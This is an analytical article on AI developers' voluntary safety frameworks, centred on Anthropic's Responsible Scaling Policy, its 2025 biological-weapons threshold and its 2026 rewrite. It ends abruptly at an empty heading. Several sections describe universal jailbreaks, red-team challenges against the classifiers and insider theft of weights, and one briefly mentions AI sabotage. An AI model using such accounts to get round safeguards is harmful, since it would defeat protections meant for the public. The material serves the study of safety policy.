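# Safety standards that AI developers write for themselves: capability thresholds, outside consultation and commitments beyond the law

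## What a conditional safety commitment is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will assess and limit the most severe risks from those models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with a Preparedness Framework, and by mid-2024 Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework. No law required the three companies to write these documents. The risks Anthropic (2023) had in mind were thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

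Such a framework centres on a conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, in which the company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place before the company goes on. The ability is the capability threshold, which some writers call a tripwire. The protections include safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

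Companies wrote these rules before their models had the abilities in question, mostly because protections take a long time to build. Defending a data centre against a foreign intelligence service may take years of preparation, so a company that waits for a positive test result starts too late. A threshold also means that the company pays for costly protections only when a model needs them. And people who disagree about the danger can agree on the rule. Someone who expects AI to help build weapons next year can sign it, and so can a sceptic who expects it to cost little beyond some testing. But this only postpones their disagreement until somebody has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

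### METR's proposal and its aims

The idea took shape at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a policy should contain: the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe, the protections a developer needs to contain catastrophic risks, a procedure for catching warning signs early, a plan for what to do if dangerous abilities arrive before the protections, and a way for others to verify that the company keeps its commitments. "Scaling" here covers any route to more capable models, including better tools and training methods. METR published the proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, but Anthropic's policy had drawn on METR's ideas, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice on its commitments.

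Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, gave three aims for it in 2026, when he was an Anthropic employee. First, public promises would press companies to prepare safeguards in time, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had itself tied to safety. Second, companies would try out practices that lawmakers could then adopt. Third, connecting abilities to specific threats would build agreement about the risks and how to reduce them. Karnofsky added that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development had never been a core goal. The 2023 text was stricter than that recollection suggests. In it, METR asked whether a developer was prepared to pause, and suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause if a model could automate AI research or bring about human extinction.

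### The weapons adviser, step by step

In September 2024, Karnofsky worked through a single commitment in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He made up the example so that companies' commercial and legal interests wouldn't influence it.

The threat is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Some of these weapons need only a modest budget and no rare materials, so most people are held back by a lack of expertise. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it this way. A capable model could make it available to anyone by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work, as a human adviser might from a distance. The threat also depends on factors other than AI. For instance, if governments restricted DNA synthesis tightly enough, a novice with expert advice might still be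 unable to build a weapon.

To define the capability threshold, Karnofsky imagined a malicious person with a college education, no deep knowledge of the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say, above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offered the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

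This is more exact than what the companies had written. OpenAI's threshold, for example, was "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training, so a tester has to guess how much improvement is meaningful. Three months after the primer, Karnofsky (2024) noted in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them, and he proposed criteria. A threshold should rest on a plausible threat, describe an ability that might arrive fairly soon, and give testers something to design a test around. The possible damage should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Protection should also be hard to provide, because a company can apply an easy remedy straight away without any if-then rule. Fraud may not cause enough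 damage to qualify, since banks would respond to the early cases with better detection.

Six abilities qualified as candidates. Besides the weapons adviser, they were helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons, helping such a state with cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws, making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

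A company then needs a capability evaluation, a test of whether its model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model in a chat with participants, learn which steps are hardest, and turn the transcripts into quicker tests. In 2024 testers mostly used the cheapest method, which was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

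A model that does badly on easy tests is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through a weapons project, but a model that passes them all may or may not be able to. Karnofsky therefore wanted companies to work out in advance the hardest tests they could run in practice, which he called limit evals. In one of these, the model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company should assume a strong possibility that it had.

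Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. A model may fail because testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or succeed because it memorised the answers from its training data. To allow for missed abilities, the company can act when results suggest that the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has reached it. The gap between the point at which the company acts and the threshold is the safety margin, or buffer.

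Once a model has the ability, the company may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both protections are needed. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so even perfect refusals give no protection after a theft. Secure storage is not enough either, because in 2024 users could still "jailbreak" the leading models, which means getting round their refusals with certain patterns of dialogue. The company tests its safeguards by having a "red team" attack them, and accepts them only if the attackers fail.

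If the protections are not ready, the company must not release the model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before there is a finished model to lock away or delete.

The company itself decides whether these conditions hold. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, two of the three published frameworks brought the board of directors or the wider staff into key decisions and mentioned plans for outside audits. Anthropic also gave one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure it kept its commitments. The officer would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

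### A safety margin in numbers

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy measured the safety margin in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. A technique that does the work of twice the calculation doubles effective compute. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, mid-training if necessary, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold margin, so a model that passed the tests should need more than six times its effective compute to become dangerous.

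Suppose a model with 10 units of effective compute clears the test, which means danger begins somewhere beyond 60 units. The next test is due at 40 units, where the model is still at least a third short of the dangerous level. If the model fails that test, Anthropic stops training before the model becomes dangerous. If the model clears it, danger lies beyond 240 units and the following test is due at 160. In general, with a margin of *b* and a test after every *k*-fold increase in effective compute, a model that only just clears one test will have reached *k/b* of the dangerous level at the next. Here that fraction is 4/6. As long as *k* is smaller than *b*, the next test comes before the model can reach the dangerous level. Training can also continue from 40 to 60 units while the testers, who may need weeks, finish their work.

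This depends on the margin being sixfold. If it were actually threefold, danger could begin at just over 30 units, and the model would pass that point before the next test.

Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for this margin, and it had good reason to be cautious, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a test score into a multiple of compute. To test whether a model could act autonomously, Anthropic planned tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and set the warning line at half the tasks, which it called conservative. That line could correspond to a threefold, sixfold or twentyfold margin, depending on how steeply ability rises with further training, which is hard to know before someone has trained the bigger model.

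Scores also reflect only what testers managed to get the model to do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a model can do. A model trained to be harmless may refuse a task it could perform, and one that hasn't been through the final stages of training may do badly for that reason.

A buffer also has to cover improvements that people find after training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which deals with limits in regulation, suggests a roughly tenfold buffer for these. That is wider than Anthropic's sixfold buffer, even though the paper describes such improvements as unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Reasoning models make the estimate harder, because users can often get more ability from them by letting them compute for longer before answering. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point in a review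 that gave one developer's framework 25 percent for its treatment of later improvements. The developer had referred to a "safety buffer" but gave little detail on how it ensured that the buffer was wide enough.

The figures from 2023 are now out of date, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The difficulty behind them persisted after the first version. In May 2025, Anthropic acted on its biological weapons threshold without knowing for certain that its model had crossed it.

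### Capability, risk and compute

A model's capabilities, its estimated risk and the compute used to train it can each trigger a safety measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes these three types of threshold.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise to accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model causes a thousand deaths (these figures are invented). This kind of threshold comes closest to what people care about, and it accounts for everything that affects the outcome, including how well the safeguards work and how many people would want to do damage. It is also the hardest to check, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to calculate a frequency from. The estimate therefore depends on expert judgement, and an outsider who doubts it can do little except consult other experts.

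Compute is much easier to check. A developer can estimate how much calculation a training run will take before it starts, and can add it up afterwards. But the total is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and that there is no clear common method for counting operations across different types of system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore treats compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

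Capability thresholds fall in between. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a test without anyone having to estimate how many terrorists there are. But the result bears on safety only if the company has understood the threat correctly and tested hard enough. Capability thresholds are probably the most workable option for a policy that a company must apply to its own models several times a year, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their frameworks around them.

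### Limits on release and on development

A threshold can stop a company from releasing a model or from building it. OpenAI's first framework, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, graded abilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its score, with safeguards counted, was medium or below, and could develop it further only if the score was high or below. Anthropic's deadline for safeguards depended on the danger. Customers or staff can misuse a model once they have access to it, so safeguards against misuse had to be ready before deployment, including deployment inside the company. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so Anthropic promised to have security measures ready before it trained a model that would cross a threshold.

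A promise about release alone would allow a company to keep a dangerous model on poorly defended servers. Limits on development prevent this, but they are much harder to honour because they can halt work that the next product depends on. Anthropic said that if a test indicated danger and the security measures were missing, it would pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real and close, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights at once, and its chief executive and head of information security would be among those considering whether to delete them.

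Google DeepMind left itself more discretion in its first framework. It said it would either pause development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests, and it chose the protections for each threshold case by case. An outsider would find it hard to tell when the company had broken such a promise.

Developers that promise a level of security need a way to measure it. Several took their measure from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report grades the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker that the protection can probably withstand.

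| Level | Attackers that the system can likely thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations |

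Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. So specialists disagree about what a company that promises SL4 has committed to.

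RAND researchers have since built on the scale. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for running trained models at SL5, which requires limited connectivity and fixed software. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies five matching levels to the know-how behind models, which is harder to guard than weights because a person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. Outsiders mostly have to guess which levels the companies meet. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, put most leading developers between SL2 and SL3, and said that none of this was public.

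### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". A company that adopts a policy this way can also change it without anyone else's agreement. It defines the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result, and if the policy is purely voluntary, no regulator can fine it for breaking the policy. The remaining check is the reaction of people such as employees, directors, customers and journalists, who can react only to what they see. Anthropic did restrict how it could change its policy. Changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish them before they took effect.

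The people who proposed these policies did not think voluntary commitments would be enough. METR expected them to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", in a paragraph it revised a month after publication because readers feared it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer also warns that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and says the law should eventually be stricter with developers than they are with themselves.

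Competition is the weak point, because a careful company that pauses may hand the lead to a careless one. METR therefore proposed an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. In 2023, Anthropic wrote a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It also said that even if other companies' language models already posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

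## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never applied to a model before. Earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2, the company's baseline, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds stronger security for the weights and filters that can block a dangerous answer even when a user has persuaded the model to give one. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but was applying the protections because it could no longer show that the model did not need them.

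### How the burden of proof moved

The decision followed from a rule that Anthropic adopted in October 2024. Under version 1.0 of its policy, the company specified its tests in advance. Under version 2.0, it had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below every threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, requires the company to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it can't make that case. In a footnote, the company said it expected a substantial period in which a model would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk.

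With the October rewrite, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the tasks that tested autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy's ambiguous text arguably required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. And in one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

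Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Missing a deadline by three days hardly matters. The missing techniques and the untested margin are more serious, since the 2023 scheme depended on both. For three of the lapses, Anthropic changed or clarified the rule. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about tasks, and dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation could not support it. For the fourth, the elicitation gaps, it promised to do better at the original task by tracking them. A deadline that leads to rushed tests isn't much use, and neither is a margin that nobody can measure, though a sceptic could say that Anthropic relaxed rules it had broken. An outsider would probably not have discovered any of the four lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

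### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic called the threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The baseline is what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023 if they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Because the baseline stays in 2023, Anthropic can't excuse a model because rival chatbots already give similar help.

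This threshold is close to Karnofsky's imagined weapons adviser, but it uses the word "significantly" where he gave a 10 percent chance of success. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would trigger stronger measures, and planned to share the list with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Keeping the list confidential hides dangerous details from the public, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking the decision.

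In practice, Anthropic's own tests covered only biology. The company relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes for chemical risks, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results, for nuclear and radiological risks.

In the system card for Opus 4, the testing report published with the model, Anthropic distinguished tests that can show a model is below a threshold from harder tests that can show it has reached one. In the test closest to a real threat, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. A group with Claude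 Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42 percent.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with internet only | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts allowed | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
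| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

Opus 4 passed the planning trial by Anthropic's own standard, since its ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and it was right to be careful with groups of that size. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86. The upper line of five was also badly placed, because no model could have reached it. With the internet group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only four.

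The other results were mixed. Opus 4 crossed the rule-in threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse on the weapons questions than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. The questions with images no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones, because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes.

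Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The model's scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle range, where the system card calls for further evaluation, so those scores alone could not clear it. The company relied on the evidence as a whole, including the planning trial and the specialists' view that Sonnet 4 was much like its predecessor. That seems reasonable, but it means the company decided both cases by judgement, using the numerical cutoffs as an aid.

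Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before the policy required them, and it expected the first attempt to need debugging. It also reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 was found to be below the threshold. It did check the model against the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, and concluded that the model was still far from it.

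### Filters, exemptions and bounties

The experts Anthropic consulted expected a novice weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company therefore designed its safeguards to block universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a subject, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. When it wrote the standard, almost anybody could find and use a universal jailbreak.

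The main defence is a pair of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. These separate language models check what the user writes and what Claude answers in real time, and block answers containing a narrow range of harmful information, which at first covered only biological weapons. To build them, researchers wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and clearly permissible. They then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each kind. The middle category is meant to keep the filters from blocking ordinary biology.

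Some organisations have a legitimate need for answers that the filters would block. Anthropic vets them by hand and can exempt them from particular filters, while continuing to monitor their use. A second set of classifiers checks conversations afterwards. These can be more powerful because nobody is waiting for a reply, but they can't block an answer. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that the first set missed and to measure how often that happens.

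Anthropic also pays outside participants in its bug bounty programme between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. If finding a good one takes a skilled person 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour, which Anthropic hopes is more attractive than selling the jailbreak. The company hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials. When a new jailbreak turns up, staff can have a language model write many variations of it, then retrain the filters on them.

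### How well the filters worked

The best evidence of how well the filters work comes from people attacking earlier versions of them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and each needed at least 33. In a previous study, 405 invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

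Anthropic cautioned that the filters it put into service might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. It tried to check this with automated tests. On a collection of attacks from earlier outside testing, the new filters scored 98.3 percent and the old ones 93.1 percent. The new filters also blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 cases built by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. These are good results against known attacks, but they provide little evidence of how well the filters would block new ones.

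Even after a successful jailbreak, a protected model may be less useful than an unprotected one. Anthropic split 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Those with an unprotected model did significantly better than those with only the internet. Those with a protected model and a working jailbreak did no better than the internet group, despite having an extra day to make up for technical problems. The company warned against assuming that this holds for every jailbreak, and the groups were small.

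Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It still concluded, without needing outside agreement, that it had met its standard, which requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. It interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, but acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible.

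In one experiment, retraining a filter on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, and the new filter took only 30 to 40 minutes to make. But the share of false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Those questions are much closer to dangerous topics than ordinary traffic is, and Anthropic expected false refusals to affect only a narrow range of use, though mostly for people who work in biology. The company described the additional computation the filters require only as "moderate".

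### Protecting the weights

For the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. The most unusual was a limit on outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights are a very large file, the limit makes them slow to steal. For example, copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second (both figures are invented) would take more than eleven days, long enough for somebody to notice. This protection was not yet assured in May 2025, when Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

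Staff who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Taking over one employee's account therefore should not be enough to steal the weights. Company laptops run only approved software, which stops simpler malware, and changes to sensitive code need extra review. 5.2 percent of employees worked on security and related areas, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the policy called for.

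The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as indiscriminate attacks by state hackers. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten private groups with comparable resources.

### The insider change of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed this standard in what it called a minor revision to a footnote. Version 2.1 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer requires protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

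In the changelog, the company argued that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than a theft, and that the few employees capable of theft don't change the risk much. The same standard applies to a threshold for automating AI research, where the company's main worry is sabotage by the AI system, which doesn't depend on stolen weights.

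The argument has a gap, because a single thief could put the weights on the internet and give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic considered this case in its safeguards report and thought it unlikely, partly because of the security standard it had just narrowed. RAND's SL3, by comparison, covers disgruntled employees. Anthropic did keep some protection against a lone insider through its two-person approval rule.

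The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic settled what the standard required a week before launch. If it had been unable to meet the old standard at launch, its policy would have required equally strong interim measures or, failing those, deleting the weights. A later account by Karnofsky, who was advising on the policy inside the company, suggests this was a real risk. Some people had thought ASL-3 meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had understood a lower bar, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the bandwidth limits. So it is unclear whether the company lowered its standard to meet it or wrote down what part of the staff already believed it to be. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the day of the release, made a broader charge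 in its title and stressed that such plans remained voluntary.

### The laboratory trial

It remained unclear whether Opus 4 was dangerous. Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests of this kind capture an amateur's chances of developing a weapon. Growing cells, unlike writing a plan, can require tacit knowledge, the skills of hand and eye that written instructions leave out. Biologists disagree about how much a lack of it holds novices back.

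Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no benefit from Claude. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. Anthropic announced in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention.

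In late February 2026, Karnofsky said that results were forthcoming from a well-resourced randomised trial, which he didn't name. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had already described a trial with the same two funders in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, dated 18 February, and he very probably meant that one.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 to get access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The three core tasks together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. No one taught the participants how to do them.

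Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). On the cell task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures on 21 of 22 recorded steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

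The result makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 was harmless. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, while the attacker in Anthropic's policy has up to a year. But the organisers supplied the equipment and materials and broke the work into separate tasks, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

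Results differ for computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, multiplying the odds of a right answer by 4.16. Much of Anthropic's testing before the release, including the planning trial, also used tasks of this kind. Its tests may therefore have measured knowledge accurately but overstated how much a novice could do in a laboratory.

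Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the laboratory evidence ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Karnofsky likewise acknowledged that, more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic could not make a good case that the risk had been low and had no compelling evidence that it was high.

### Whether the policy made the difference

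Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its scaling policy. He wrote that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose work the classifiers interrupted, and the companies that sell Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. Because the goal was public and had the leadership's support, the Responsible Scaling Officer had grounds to insist on their cooperation.

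Karnofsky recalled that when somebody proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the safeguards report.

He is not a neutral witness, since he helped invent these policies and worked on this one. But he wrote his account to justify replacing much of it in February 2026, so he also had a reason to dwell on its faults. Published documents support part of his account. Anthropic described its planned filters, monitoring and two-person access to the weights in October 2024, seven months before it used them on Opus 4. It put the new filters on Opus 4 but not on Sonnet 4. If it had wanted them for general reasons, such as its reputation, it would probably have protected both models, so it seems to have used the threshold to decide which model got them.

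Karnofsky's claim about timing and coordination is convincing, but it is harder to say whether Anthropic would have built the filters without a written policy. A company that believed its model might help to make biological weapons could have built them anyway. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards in 2025 when it first gave a model its High rating for biology, but it too had a framework, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

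He was also "pretty uncertain" whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort, and wondered whether moderate protection across more subjects would have been better. He welcomed the policy's role in getting Anthropic to build up its security capacity, and thought the bandwidth limits were a reasonable bet. But he worried that concentrating on protecting the model weights had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect the company against a wider range of attacks.

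## Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026

Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost. The next level would have been much harder because it meant protecting model weights from governments. On 24 February 2026, before it had to meet that level, the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic kept its existing protections but no longer promised to stop training and releasing models if it couldn't build stronger protections in time.

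### The pause promise and its exception

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the matching safety procedures. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

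Version 2.2 also explained how a pause would work. If one model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't have it yet, staff would track the abilities of any newer model during training. Once the newer model matched the first model's abilities, they would stop training it until the security was ready. Only missing security could pause training in this way. If the filters against misuse were late, Anthropic could keep training the model but couldn't release it without equally strong interim measures.

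The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how Anthropic widened it. Their post appeared on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and gives their own views. The 2023 exception for extreme emergencies applied only where AI would help to defend against the danger. From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The grounds were that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

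In 2023, Anthropic had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, but with this clause, a year later, it accepted roughly that excuse. The clause was also looser than the one METR had proposed, which required a developer to exhaust other ways of preventing the risk before going ahead. Few readers would have noticed the change, because Anthropic put the clause in a footnote to a sentence about how it amends the policy and left it out of the changelog's list of notable changes. The changelog entry for version 2.0 describes the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

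### How binding the promise was

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, maintains that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund note that others consider the old promise stronger than the company now suggests. In their view, Anthropic made the pause look binding and then failed to correct people who believed it was.

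Whether the policy promised a pause depends on which version people relied on. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could always amend the policy with its board's approval. But the 2023 version made an exception only for emergencies, so people had good grounds to read it as a firm promise to pause. After October 2024 the promise was conditional on what competitors did, although someone who read only the executive summary would not have known.

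Karnofsky, a senior adviser on the policy, has also said that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. So when Anthropic published version 2.2 that May, with the promise in its first sentence, he had been arguing for three months that the company should give it up. This suggests that outsiders had a poor idea of how secure the promise was, though it doesn't make the promise insincere, since the company hadn't yet decided.

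### Version 2.2 and version 3.0 compared

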